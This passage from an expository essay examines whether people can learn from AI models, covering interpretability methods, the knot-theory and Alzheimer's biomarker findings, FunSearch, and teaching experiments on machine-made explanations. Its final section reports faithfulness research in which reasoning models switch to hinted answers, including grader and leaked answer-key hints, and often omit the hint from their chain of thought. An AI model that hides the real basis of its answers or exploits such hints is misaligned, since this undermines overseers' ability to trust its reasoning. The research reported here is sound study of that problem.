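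But the list gives intermediate results without the calculation. Someone who sees "nine" and then "seven" can guess that the model squared 3 and subtracted 2, but can't see how it did either. Much of the model's work also never appears in the list. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish text, it named the language as French when asked but kept writing in Spanish. Someone relying on the lens would have predicted that answer correctly but been wrong about what the model wrote next.

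The lens has a more basic drawback for anyone hoping to learn from superhuman models. It can only describe an activation using single words or pieces of words from the model's vocabulary, although Gurnee and colleagues have begun extending it to phrases. There may be no such word for knowledge that only machines have, a worry Schut and colleagues also had about describing AlphaZero's concepts. Someone reading the lens's output might not notice that anything was missing.

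### When an AI system reads the internals

Few people would spend hours on every prompt, and nobody could name 30 million features by hand, so researchers have given much of this work to language models. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. GPT-4 read passages in which a neuron was active and wrote a short description of the neuron. It then used the description to predict the neuron's activity in other passages, and the researchers scored the description by how well the prediction matched the actual activity. Most descriptions scored poorly, but the process needed almost no human labour.

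A person who reads such descriptions is reading a second model's explanation of the network rather than studying the network directly. Like any explanation, it can be convincing but wrong. Errors also add up. If each label has a 90 percent chance of being right and the errors are independent, an explanation that depends on ten labels has only a 35 percent chance of having them all right.

The scoring helps, but it tests whether a language model can use the description, and a person might not make the same predictions from it. A description can also predict a feature's activity well but miss what the feature does. For example, "active on French text" may be accurate for a feature that makes the model write more politely. To find out what a feature does, someone has to alter it and see how the model's output changes.

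Depending on an AI's summary is reasonable if checking it is much easier than producing it. A person could test a random sample of the labels, or ask for predictions of what will happen when they switch off part of the model. Gross and colleagues' proofs could in principle provide a stronger check, because software can verify the guarantee whoever or whatever suggested the explanation behind it. This would show that the explanation was good enough to prove something about the model, but a person would still have to understand it.

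### Whether the work can scale

The most optimistic researchers expect people to eventually understand large models in detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can handle new cases only because it has picked up regularities in the world, and that regularities are by definition compressible. On their view, a network that generalises therefore contains an explanation that researchers can try to extract. They also assume that people can understand the algorithms it has learned. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and say that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless it is true. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that the company aimed to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027. Finding problems is easier than understanding everything a model does, so the company could reach this goal even if the principle is false.

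The principle is much harder to defend than the argument leading up to it. Something compressible can still be too long for a person to follow once compressed, as Suzuki and Wang's inequality on faithful explanations illustrates. Modular addition is also a favourable case, because one simple method accounts for all of the network's performance, and removing everything else improves the network. In Anthropic's smaller language model, by contrast, removing what the dictionary doesn't capture changes the most likely next word about half the time.

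Other researchers have settled for useful partial results. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 the team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards methods that help with practical problems. In his contribution to the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda reports that he reproduced the Jacobian lens's core results on an open model. He expects the lens to be "useful (but limited)", mainly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour. He also expects it to raise many false alarms and miss important things. An auditor can still use it, because they can test each suggestion separately without a full account of the model.

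Critics think this approach studies networks at the wrong level. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that a model taking up terabytes probably can't be reduced to an explanation short enough for people to grasp. People study other complex systems, such as the weather, through large-scale patterns without following each molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should do the same. They also argue that years of work on the approach have brought little practical benefit. If Freeborn is right to suspect that a network's competence is scattered over many fragments, that would support their case, because an accurate list of the fragments might be too long to use.

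The critics are probably right about complete explanations of large models. Their argument is weaker against partial ones, because a person can learn how a model does one thing without learning how it does everything, as Jenner and colleagues did with forced mates. The lens is also close to the kind of large-scale description the critics want, although it came from researchers who study internals. Neither side has much evidence about people. These studies test an explanation by changing the network and measuring the effect. They could also measure simulatability, which is how well people can predict the model's answers, by comparing people who have the explanation with people who have only read examples of those answers.

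## Scientific findings people drew from trained networks

Jenner and colleagues explained part of a chess network as looking ahead, which players already understood. But a network may also have learned facts about its subject that nobody knows yet, and some researchers examine networks mainly to find them.

### Using a model as a microscope

Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the insides of neural networks, suggested that people could use a trained model to learn about the world without letting it act. His colleague Nick Cammarata named the idea microscope AI. As AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger interpreted it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), developers would train a model to predict data, study what it had learned, and use those findings to decide what to do themselves. For example, a microscope version of Google Translate would be an interface to all the knowledge about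 languages that the model contains but doesn't output, rather than a tool for getting translations.

Olah saw microscope AI partly as a safer alternative to building AI systems that take actions. He agreed with critics that systems that take actions would probably be more competitive, so he placed more hope in using interpretability to check models for faults. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares microscope AI with ten other proposals.

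Olah expected the microscope to get easier to use as models improved, but only up to a point. He thought weak networks have muddled concepts because they lack the capacity for better ones, and that the concepts become clearer as networks approach human ability. Past that level, he expected them to stay clear but become alien to humans. If so, a microscope would become harder to use on superhuman models, which people could learn the most from. Hubinger thought people with AI assistance might still be able to understand these models.

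### A theorem about knots

The best-known success is in pure mathematics. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, used a network to find a link between two ways of describing knots. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it with invariants, which are quantities that stay the same when the loop is pulled around but not cut. One invariant, the signature, is an even whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from geometry, because the space around most knots has a natural curved shape with its own lengths and volume. Nobody had known of a connection between the signature and this geometry.

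The researchers used software to compute the invariants of about 2.7 million knots. They trained a network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements, and it was right for 78 percent of new knots, compared with 25 percent by chance. When it was wrong, it was off by 2, the smallest possible error. Ordinary software can calculate the signature exactly, so the predictions were useful only as a sign of a connection between the signature and the geometric measurements.

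To find out which measurements the network relied on, the researchers calculated

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

Here $x_i$ is one measurement, $L$ is the network's error and $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of knots. A large $r_i$ means that a small change in the measurement tends to change the error a lot. Three measurements had clearly larger $r_i$ than the rest, and a new network given only those three did as well as the original.

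All three describe a tube around the knot. If we cut the tube's surface open and flatten it, we get a parallelogram. One side, with length $\lambda$, runs along the knot. The other, $\mu$, goes once around the tube. It's a complex number because its direction matters as well as its length, so it accounts for two of the three numbers. The mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the natural slope:

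$$\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu) = \frac{\lambda\,\text{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2}$$

The slope is zero if the parallelogram is a rectangle and moves away from zero as the parallelogram leans. Suppose someone starts on a loop around the tube and walks in a straight line at right angles to the loop until they meet it again. The slope measures how far around the tube they have drifted.

The signature of a hyperbolic knot is roughly half its slope. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with $\lambda = 27.72$ and $\mu = -1.28 + 0.51i$, so the slope is −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the signature is −8. A linear formula using only the slope predicts the signature with 78 percent accuracy, the same as the network, which has roughly 200,000 parameters.

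### A failed conjecture and a proof

The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature, $|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)|$, is at most a fixed multiple of the knot's volume plus a constant. The conjecture held for several large sets of knots. The mathematicians then built about 36,000 unusual knots to look for counterexamples, and found some.

In one family of knots from the proof paper, the gap between the slope and twice the signature outgrows any fixed multiple of the volume. These knots are made by twisting together three strands of a knot that run in the same direction. Each full twist lowers the slope by about 9 and twice the signature by about 8, so the gap grows by about 1. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists there are.

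The corrected theorem includes another geometric measurement, the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot has a very narrow part. For some constant $c$ and every knot with this kind of geometry,

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \leq \frac{c \cdot \text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}$$

Heavy twisting makes the radius small, which makes the right-hand side large enough. For most knots the radius isn't especially small, and the researchers' calculations suggest that $c$ could be as low as 0.3.

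The proof also explains the connection. Davies and colleagues show how to build a surface whose edge is the knot and winds around the tube at close to the natural slope. An older theorem gives the signature from any such surface as half the winding number plus an error that depends on how complicated the surface is. The volume and the injectivity radius limit how complicated the surface has to be.

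Mathematicians could use this knowledge without the network, for example to study surgery on a knot, which means removing the tube around the knot and gluing it back in with a different twist. Most choices of twist produce a space with the same kind of curved geometry, but a few exceptional ones don't. The theorem implies that the exceptional choices lie near minus twice the signature. For one well-known knot with signature −8, they lie between 16 and 20. The researchers think nobody had noticed this pattern before. People gained understanding in the sense used at the start, since they can say why the connection holds and apply it to new problems.

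### What the network contributed

The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought the press had greatly exaggerated the network's part in this. In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), he divides the project into 11 steps and finds machine learning in only two of them: training the network until it showed a connection, and picking out the three important numbers. People chose the question and the measurements, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem. He also argues that with so few inputs and such a simple relationship, ordinary statistics would probably have been enough.

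He may be right about the statistics, though he didn't run the comparison. The connection isn't linear in the original three numbers, so the simplest methods could have missed some of it, but more flexible ones were available. The mathematicians also measured only how sensitive the network's error was to each input, and learned nothing about how its hidden layers worked. That was enough because they knew what the three numbers meant, which fits Chen and colleagues' conclusion that an explanation is useful to people who bring their own knowledge.

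Davis also objects to the claim that the network guided anyone's intuition. He argues that no teacher would try to give students a feel for a subject by saying that some pattern usually holds and depends mostly on three quantities. In his view, the mathematicians learned from the network only which ideas were worth pursuing.

Davis gives the network much more credit for the second result in the Davies and colleagues paper. That result concerns orderings of a list. Any two suitable orderings have a polynomial that is important in the study of symmetry, and a graph of the orderings between them, linked by swaps. Mathematicians had suspected for 40 years that the shape of the graph determines the polynomial, but a graph can have 362,880 points, far too many for anyone to grasp intuitively.

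A network predicted the polynomials fairly well from the graphs, and better from a part of each graph that earlier work had suggested. The researchers then looked at which links mattered most to its predictions. Unexpectedly many of these links stood for swaps involving the first or last place in the list, although the network's input did not show which swap each link stood for. This led the mathematicians to find that each graph splits into two simpler pieces, and they proved a formula that gives the polynomial from the pieces.

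A graph can be split in several ways, and the proof covers only one. The researchers conjectured that every way works and checked this on more than three million graphs. Proving this conjecture would settle the old question. The network provided a clue that people had missed and would have had trouble finding with simpler statistics, but experts still had to work out what it meant.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

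In biology it is much harder to tell whether a pattern is real, because patterns can't be proved. A recent example is *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models. Goodfire examined how Pleiades, a model built by the company Prima Mente, detects Alzheimer's disease from blood.

Dying cells release short pieces of DNA into the blood. Pleiades is a neural network with 7 billion parameters, trained on human DNA sequences and the methyl groups attached to them, which are chemical marks that help control genes. A second network combines Pleiades's activations for many DNA fragments into one prediction per person. Prima Mente trained the second network on DNA fragments from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had been diagnosed with Alzheimer's.

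Goodfire used probes and found that the last layer of Pleiades contained information about both the methylation and the length of each fragment. It then trained a dictionary of features, similar to those Anthropic built for its language models, and measured which features drove the diagnosis. Nine of them accounted for most of the performance, and all nine closely tracked fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier work had linked it to Alzheimer's.

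They tested the idea with a simple formula that didn't use Pleiades. They took seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. Many of these measured the share of fragments too short to wrap around a nucleosome, the protein spool on which cells wind their DNA. They fitted the formula to the original 81 people and tried it on 25 others from a separate study. They did the same with older kinds of marker.

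| What the formula used | Score on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The score is the chance that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher value than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Fragment length scored highest of the three kinds of marker, but the intervals overlap considerably. With 25 people, the test gives some evidence that fragment length carries information about the disease and only weak evidence that it is better than methylation. The combined formula did no better than guessing on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests it isn't just detecting general damage to the brain.

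These are the companies' own results. Goodfire calls the work an early proof of concept and says tests on larger groups are under way. It also warns that fragment length might reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease. GEN, a biotechnology trade publication, reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89 percent success rate, or 97 percent when combined with protein markers. But those figures are for the whole model, so they can't confirm what Goodfire found inside it.

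If the finding holds up, people will have learned which measurement to examine. Biologists already study fragment length as a way to detect cancer early, so they didn't need to learn a new concept. The three measurements in the knot study were also already familiar to specialists. In both cases, people used the network to find an unexpected relationship between things specialists could already measure, which is much easier to understand than one of the alien concepts Olah expected.

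### Formulas and programs that people can read

Researchers can avoid some of the work of interpreting a network by having the computer produce a readable result, such as an equation. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, recommend methods that search for the shortest equation that fits the data or reproduces a network's behaviour. In one example, a network compresses a video of a swinging pendulum into two numbers, the angle and how fast it is changing. A second method then describes how those numbers change, using as few terms as possible from a list. Physicists have known the pendulum equation for centuries, so the example shows only how the method works.

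*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that returns a computer program. A language model writes many variations of a short program, and a separate evaluator runs and scores each one. The best programs go back to the language model as examples to improve on.

Researchers tried FunSearch on the cap set problem, which the card game Set illustrates. Each card has four properties, such as colour and shape, and each property has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every property, they are all the same or all different. The goal is to find the largest collection of cards that contains no set. With four properties, that collection has 20 of the 81 cards. Mathematicians also study the problem with more properties. With eight, there are 6,561 possible cards, and the largest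 known collection had 496 until FunSearch found a program that builds one with 512.

A bare list of 512 cards would be as uninformative as a chess endgame database. Running the program produces the collection, so the code shows exactly how the collection arises, though not how the language model came to write the code. Mathematicians can also look for patterns in it. In a program for a closely related problem, the researchers noticed that the 12 coordinates fell into four groups of three, and that rotating the coordinates within a group left the solution unchanged. They then searched only for solutions with this symmetry, which raised the best known lower bound on how fast the largest collections grow from a factor of 2.2180 per added property to 2.2202.

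So people learned something from the code that they could use in a new search, though they still needed a computer to run it. Finding the symmetry also doesn't explain why the best collections should have it. Vinuesa and colleagues' short equations have a similar limitation, since an equation can fit the data without explaining why it holds.

### Whether opacity is the main obstacle

The knot theorem suggests that scientists can learn from a model without first understanding it. The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues for this view in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*. She holds that the main obstacle to learning from a model is usually a lack of evidence connecting it to the thing it is supposed to explain, which she calls link uncertainty.

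Her main example is a fully transparent model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated, even though the rule allowed every coin to stay in a mixed neighbourhood. But at first the model showed only that mild preferences could produce segregation, not that they do so in real cities. Even limited evidence of that came only years later, from surveys of real people's preferences.

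Scientists can also leave parts of a model unexamined without losing anything. Someone using Schelling's model on a computer doesn't need to know what language the program is written in, and a climate scientist whose model calculates factorials doesn't need to know which of several methods the computer uses. Sullivan thinks much of what is hidden in a neural network may be just as irrelevant to the scientist's question. In later work, Sullivan adds that the higher-level features a model relies on do matter.

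Some philosophers reply that this works only for a weak kind of understanding, and that explaining a phenomenon with a model requires knowing more about the model. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, has a different objection. Schelling invented his rule, so he needed evidence that it applied to real people. A machine learning model is fitted to real data, so it is already connected to its subject. In her view, scientists usually lack knowledge of the causes behind the patterns the model has found. She compares such models to phenomenological models, which describe a regularity without explaining it. A tide table based only on past records is a simple example.

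Sullivan is right about the knots. The mathematicians got the understanding they wanted from a proof about knots, without ever working out how the network computed its answers. But they did have to examine the model enough to see which inputs mattered. Researchers also had to examine Pleiades, because accurate diagnoses alone would never have suggested fragment length. A model's opacity seems to hinder people more in finding a good hypothesis than in understanding the subject once they have one.

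Sullivan's and Jensen's worries both apply to the Alzheimer's finding, and they call for different experiments. Researchers could split blood samples from the same people and handle the portions differently, to check whether fragment length reflects the disease or the handling. If it reflects the disease, they would still have to find out why Alzheimer's changes how dying cells cut up their DNA, and Pleiades may not contain the answer.

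## Experiments that teach people with machine-made explanations

Specialists used hints about which inputs a network relied on to work out the knot theorem and the fragment-length finding themselves. A machine could instead put what it has learned into words or rules and teach it to people who don't know the subject. Researchers have tried this in controlled experiments with simple tasks, where they can measure how much the explanations help.

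### Michie's criterion

Donald Michie's group had tried to teach John Roycroft the chess ending with two bishops against a knight, and in 1988 Michie proposed a standard for such teaching. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes his three levels of machine learning. A weak learner gets better at predicting as it sees more data. A strong learner also states what it has learned in explicit symbols, such as rules. An ultra-strong learner can teach those rules to people, who then do better at the task than they would by studying the data alone. AlphaZero plays chess very well but is a weak learner in this sense.

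To test for ultra-strong learning, researchers give two similar groups the same examples $E$. One group also gets an explanation of $M(E)$, which is what the machine learned from those examples. Both groups then face new cases without help, and the effect of the explanation is

$$E_{ex} = C_{ex} - C_h$$

where $C_{ex}$ is the average score of the group with the explanation and $C_h$ that of the group without it. The machine meets Michie's standard if the difference is positive and too large to put down to chance.

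Testing people who were given an explanation against a group who weren't is much stricter than asking people whether the explanation helped, since people tend to overrate their understanding until they have to use it. It's also stricter than testing the same people before and after a lesson, because both groups get the same practice. The comparison can also show that an explanation made people worse, which readers who liked it would be unlikely to notice.

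### A rule that people could use but not find

Most of these experiments use inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces rules people can read. The system gets background facts and looks for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. For example, it might learn from facts about a family that X is a grandparent of Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y.

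*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reported the first experimental demonstration of Michie's criterion. The team first tested how well people understood short programs about family relations, in which some concepts had meaningless names. People who recognised the concept behind a name understood the program better, as the team had expected, while those who spent longer reading tended to understand less. Participants found definitions that refer to themselves, such as that of "ancestor", particularly hard.

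The test of teaching used made-up chemistry. Participants saw facts that linked codes such as "ab" and "ac" by one of two relations, q1 and q2. They also saw which pairs of codes had a property called "exo" and which didn't. A system called Metagol learned that a pair is exo if two links, each either q1 or q2, lead from one code to the other. This is the definition of a grandparent, with q1 and q2 in place of father and mother.

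Participants couldn't work out the rule from the examples, but they applied it correctly to new cases once they had Metagol's definition. Muggleton and colleagues conclude that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand from an explanation. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to learn from a superhuman model. However, the participants already knew what a grandparent is, so they may have needed only a clear statement of a familiar pattern. They also included 43 students with a good background in Prolog, a language for writing such rules. And the experiment showed only that people could follow a rule, not that they could say why it holds.

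### The Island Game

The computer scientist Lun Ai is the first author of three later studies. The earliest, *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020), reports three trials in teaching people noughts and crosses, which showed no consistent benefit. The researchers thought that the adults already played too well to improve much and that the amount of information overwhelmed the schoolchildren in one trial.

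They then disguised the game as the Island Game, in which two players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding all three territories on one island or three territories with the same resource. Each winning combination corresponds to a line in noughts and crosses, but few people notice this.

A program called MIPlain learned the winning rules by playing. The rules rely on pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. To win in three, the player first makes a move that creates exactly one pair, which the opponent has to block, and then looks for a move that wins in two.

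The main experiment compared two groups of 29 people, recruited online and selected for average starting scores. Everyone learned what a pair was, answered 15 questions, practised on nine positions and then answered 15 more questions. Both groups saw the right answers during practice, but one group also got explanations in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules, of why the right move worked and the wrong one failed.

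The explanations helped people find wins in two moves (p = 0.028, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than 3 percent of the time). They made no clear difference to wins in one move. For wins in three moves, the group with explanations started level with the other group but got worse after the lesson (p = 0.005).

The researchers also asked some participants to explain their moves, which is closer to a test of understanding. Among people recruited online, 2 of 37 answers about two-move wins described the strategy well after a lesson with explanations, compared with 1 of 33 after a lesson without them. So the explanations improved people's play, but few of them could describe what they were doing. Students did better, with 9 good answers out of 23 compared with 1 out of 9, but these came from only 13 people. Nobody explained a three-move win well.

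### The cognitive window

Ai and colleagues proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls inside a "cognitive window". It has to be short enough for people to learn, and using it has to take less effort than solving the problem without it. They write the limits as

$$E_{ex} < 0 \ \text{ if } \ |S| > B, \qquad B = m^n p^{(1+j)n}$$

$$E_{ex} \leq 0 \ \text{ if } \ \text{Cog}(\text{explanation}) \geq \text{Cog}(\text{basic method})$$

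Here $|S|$ is the number of possible rule sets a learner would have to search to find the right one, and $B$ is the largest such number the group can handle. The researchers assume that people build each rule by choosing one of $m$ templates and filling up to $1+j$ slots with any of $p$ basic concepts. The number $n$ is how many rules everyone in the group can take in.

The Island Game has four templates, two basic concepts and at most two conditions in a rule, which gives $4 \times 2^3 = 32$ possibilities for each rule. People recruited online could manage about two rules, so their limit was $32^2$, or 1,024 possibilities. The students could manage about four, so their limit was roughly a million. The strategy for winning in three moves takes seven rules, which gives about 34 billion possibilities.

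Cog measures the effort of using a method by counting the symbols a person has to keep track of. A board counts as ten symbols, one for the board and one for each square. Finding one legal move takes 34 symbols, including the question, the answer and the result. The basic method is the one that needs the least prior knowledge, which in this game means trying moves and looking for a win.

Suppose you are playing X at noughts and crosses. You hold two opposite corners, your opponent holds the centre and a third corner, and it's your turn. The basic method is to try all five empty squares, consider the four possible replies to each, and look for a winning move in each of the 20 resulting positions. With MIPlain's rule, you only look for a move that gives you two pairs and your opponent none. Taking the last corner does this. It blocks your opponent's diagonal and leaves two edges of the board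 with an X at each end and an empty square between, and your opponent can't block both.

This rule is inside the window, but the rules for the other two kinds of win are not.

| Win in | Rules to learn | Less effort than the basic method? | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 1 | No | No clear difference |
| Two moves | 2 | Yes | Better play |
| Three moves | 7 | Yes | Worse play |

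The rule for winning in one move is to complete a line, which people would try anyway. The rules for winning in three moves would save people a lot of effort, but they seem to have learned only some of these rules, which can be worse than learning none.

The theory fits these results well, partly because Ai and colleagues used the strategies participants wrote down in the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could take in. A stronger test would measure this limit in one task and use it to predict which explanations will do harm in another.

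### Teaching a method in parts

People may be able to learn a long explanation if it comes in parts. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, tested this with merge sort, a method for putting a list in order. It merges two ordered rows by repeatedly taking the smaller of their first items. It starts with single items, then merges the resulting rows until one is left. For example, 4, 6, 5, 2, 3, 1 becomes the rows 4 6, 2 5 and 1 3, then 2 4 5 6 and 1 3, and finally 1 2 3 4 5 6.

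Participants put fruit in order of weight, using a balance that compared two pieces at a time. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 who scored near the average on a reasoning test. These 79 were in four groups of about 20. Two groups learned to merge before they practised sorting, and the other two practised sorting first. One group in each pair also got explanations of merging, based on rules a machine had learned, but no group got explanations of sorting.

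People who learned merging first were better at sorting (p = 0.001). The researchers attribute this to fewer possibilities remaining once someone knows how to merge, since the machine then needed only three more rules for sorting instead of five. The explanations did not significantly affect how well people merged or sorted.

The researchers also compared each person's sequence of weighings with 24 versions of known sorting methods. Among those who learned merging first without explanations, the number who used something like merge sort at least once rose from 2 of 20 in practice to 9 in the test. Among those who learned in the same order with explanations, the number using something like quick sort rose instead, from 7 to 13. Quick sort chooses one item and divides the rest into lighter and heavier items.

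Merge sort and quick sort are efficient methods that few people would expect beginners to find in one session. But the group that came closest to rediscovering merge sort had not read the machine's explanations. Ai and colleagues think the explanations helped in another way, because among people who read them, answers that resembled quick sort scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the other answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is weak evidence, since they looked at several methods in each group and reported the clearest changes.

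The cognitive window would explain why the explanations didn't raise scores, since merging is so easy that the machine's rules save no effort. But the groups had only 20 people each, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

### Explanations written by language models

In these studies, researchers turned the machine's rules into readable explanations by hand, which takes too much work for large subjects. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, had language models do it. The task was to find the one faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best test is the one that divides the suspects most evenly. If a test splits the suspects $V$ into groups $V^+$ and $V^-$, the information it gives is

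$$I = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q), \qquad q = \frac{\min(|V^+|, |V^-|)}{|V|}$$

With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information, while a test that separates one suspect from the other seven gives 0.54 bits.

A logic system learned this strategy as a series of five programs. Two language models trained on computer code then described what the programs did, and another model turned their descriptions into explanations. Three language models scored these explanations higher than the handwritten ones from the Island Game and merge-sort studies. The researchers checked the highest-scoring explanations for mistakes and chose from them for the lesson.

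They then taught 144 people. Forty got no explanation, 62 got the language models' explanations, and 42 got short ones written by experts. Everyone took a test on circuits and on two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. In the analyses the researchers had planned in advance, the type of explanation made no significant difference to scores on any of the three topics (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

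The researchers then looked separately at the 56 people who had done best on their first question. In this group, the experts' explanations improved performance on circuits by 1.08 standard deviations compared with no explanation, a large effect, and by 0.97 compared with the language models' explanations. The language models' explanations did no better than no explanation. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and 56 people in three groups is a small sample, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The evidence is stronger that the language models' explanations brought no detectable benefit, even though other language models had rated them highly.

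The language model's explanations are much longer than the experts'. To teach people how to choose a test, the experts used about 40 words, telling them to note the sizes of the two groups for each test and pick the test whose smaller group is largest. The language model used more than 300 words and introduced four named tools, including a "Group Size Calculator" and an "Optimal Test Finder", before explaining how to use them. The researchers had asked for concise explanations, but the scores also depended on depth, creativity and level of detail.

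High scores didn't guarantee that an explanation was correct either. Readers who followed one rejected explanation would count the parts before and after each test point along a single path, which fails in circuits that branch. The three models still scored that explanation 8, 6 and 9. Newer language models may write shorter and more accurate lessons, but finding out whether those lessons work would require a trial with people.

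### Predicting an algorithm by watching it

These experiments tried to teach people about the task, or $f$ in Chen and colleagues' notation. People can also learn $g$, what a particular algorithm will do, by watching it. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) propose that people can do this well only if the algorithm meets three conditions:

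- **Available:** people recognise the concept that the algorithm uses.
- **Compact:** its behaviour amounts to a single concept in people's minds.
- **Aligned:** it applies the concept in the way that the person would.

A language model that picks out posts about politics probably meets all three, although it may use hundreds of billions of parameters. A program that judged politeness by counting the word "please" would be far simpler, but it would often disagree with people about which posts were polite.

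The researchers tested this with 1,250 people and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts on social media. Each participant saw posts ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how it worked, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. People were most accurate with algorithms that met all three conditions, including some that used language models. They did little better than guessing with algorithms that failed even one condition, including some as simple as counting words.

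So the size of a model doesn't by itself stop people from predicting what it will do. But the alignment condition nearly assumes this result, because people who know which concept an algorithm uses, and would apply it the same way, are bound to predict the algorithm well. The more informative finding is that people could often identify the concept just by looking at a ranked list.

Alignment is also the condition a superhuman model is least likely to meet. If AlphaZero evaluated moves exactly as grandmasters do, it would play no better than they do. Its queen retreat to c1 may also fail the first condition, because players have no name for the idea behind it. Teaching can make a concept available, as the Island Game lesson did with pairs, but only after someone has found a concept worth teaching.

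### How far the results carry over

Human experts already understood everything taught in these experiments, so the studies show how well people learn from machine-made explanations but not whether such explanations can teach something no human understands. The experts' knowledge also improved the lessons. In the circuit study, the researchers knew the right answer, so they could reject explanations that scored well but were wrong. Nobody could do this reliably if no human knew the answer.

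The learners were also mostly beginners, and they took the test soon after a short lesson. Specialists should be able to take in longer explanations, because they already have chunks for many of the ideas. How much longer is unknown, because the limit in the cognitive window depends on the group and nobody has measured it for groups such as grandmasters.

Explanations from a superhuman model should meet one of the window's two conditions more easily, because people's own methods are much worse than the model's and an explanation has more room to help. The limit on length is probably harder to meet. The rules for winning a disguised game of noughts and crosses in three moves were already too much for the people in the Island Game study, and a superhuman model's reasons may be far longer. Teaching merging before sorting helped, which suggests that teaching the parts of a long explanation in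 a good order can make it easier to learn, but only if someone can find parts that make sense separately.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* proposes a more demanding version of Michie's test, in which scientists taught by an AI would have to solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before. The four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions came closest to taking such a test, but the experiment had no comparison group.

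## Language models explaining their own answers

Unlike AlphaGo, which couldn't explain its 37th move against Lee Sedol, a language model will reply when asked why it gave an answer, but the reply can fail in three ways. It may be unfaithful, meaning it doesn't match the process that produced the answer. It may be too hard to follow. Or it may persuade the person that the answer is right without teaching them anything. Solving one of these problems needn't solve the others, since a clear reply can still be unfaithful, and a reply can persuade people who haven't followed it.

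### Hints that models leave out

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they answer. Developers train reasoning models to write long ones. Nobody can compare a chain of thought with everything the model computed, so researchers introduce something that should affect the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one of the options. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should acknowledge it. The usual measure is

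$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{switches to the hinted option that acknowledge the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

Yanda Chen and colleagues (a different group from the Chen, Feng and colleagues who proved the theorems about explanations) used this design in 2025. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that they tried six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, the models mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

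Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of the 10,276 cases where they switched answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 percent. The kind of hint affected the rate a good deal, but model size made little difference.

| What the hint told the model | Switches that acknowledged the hint |
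|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 54% |
| A tag attached to the question lists this option as the answer | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 78% |
| Someone found this option by breaking into the answer key | 79% |

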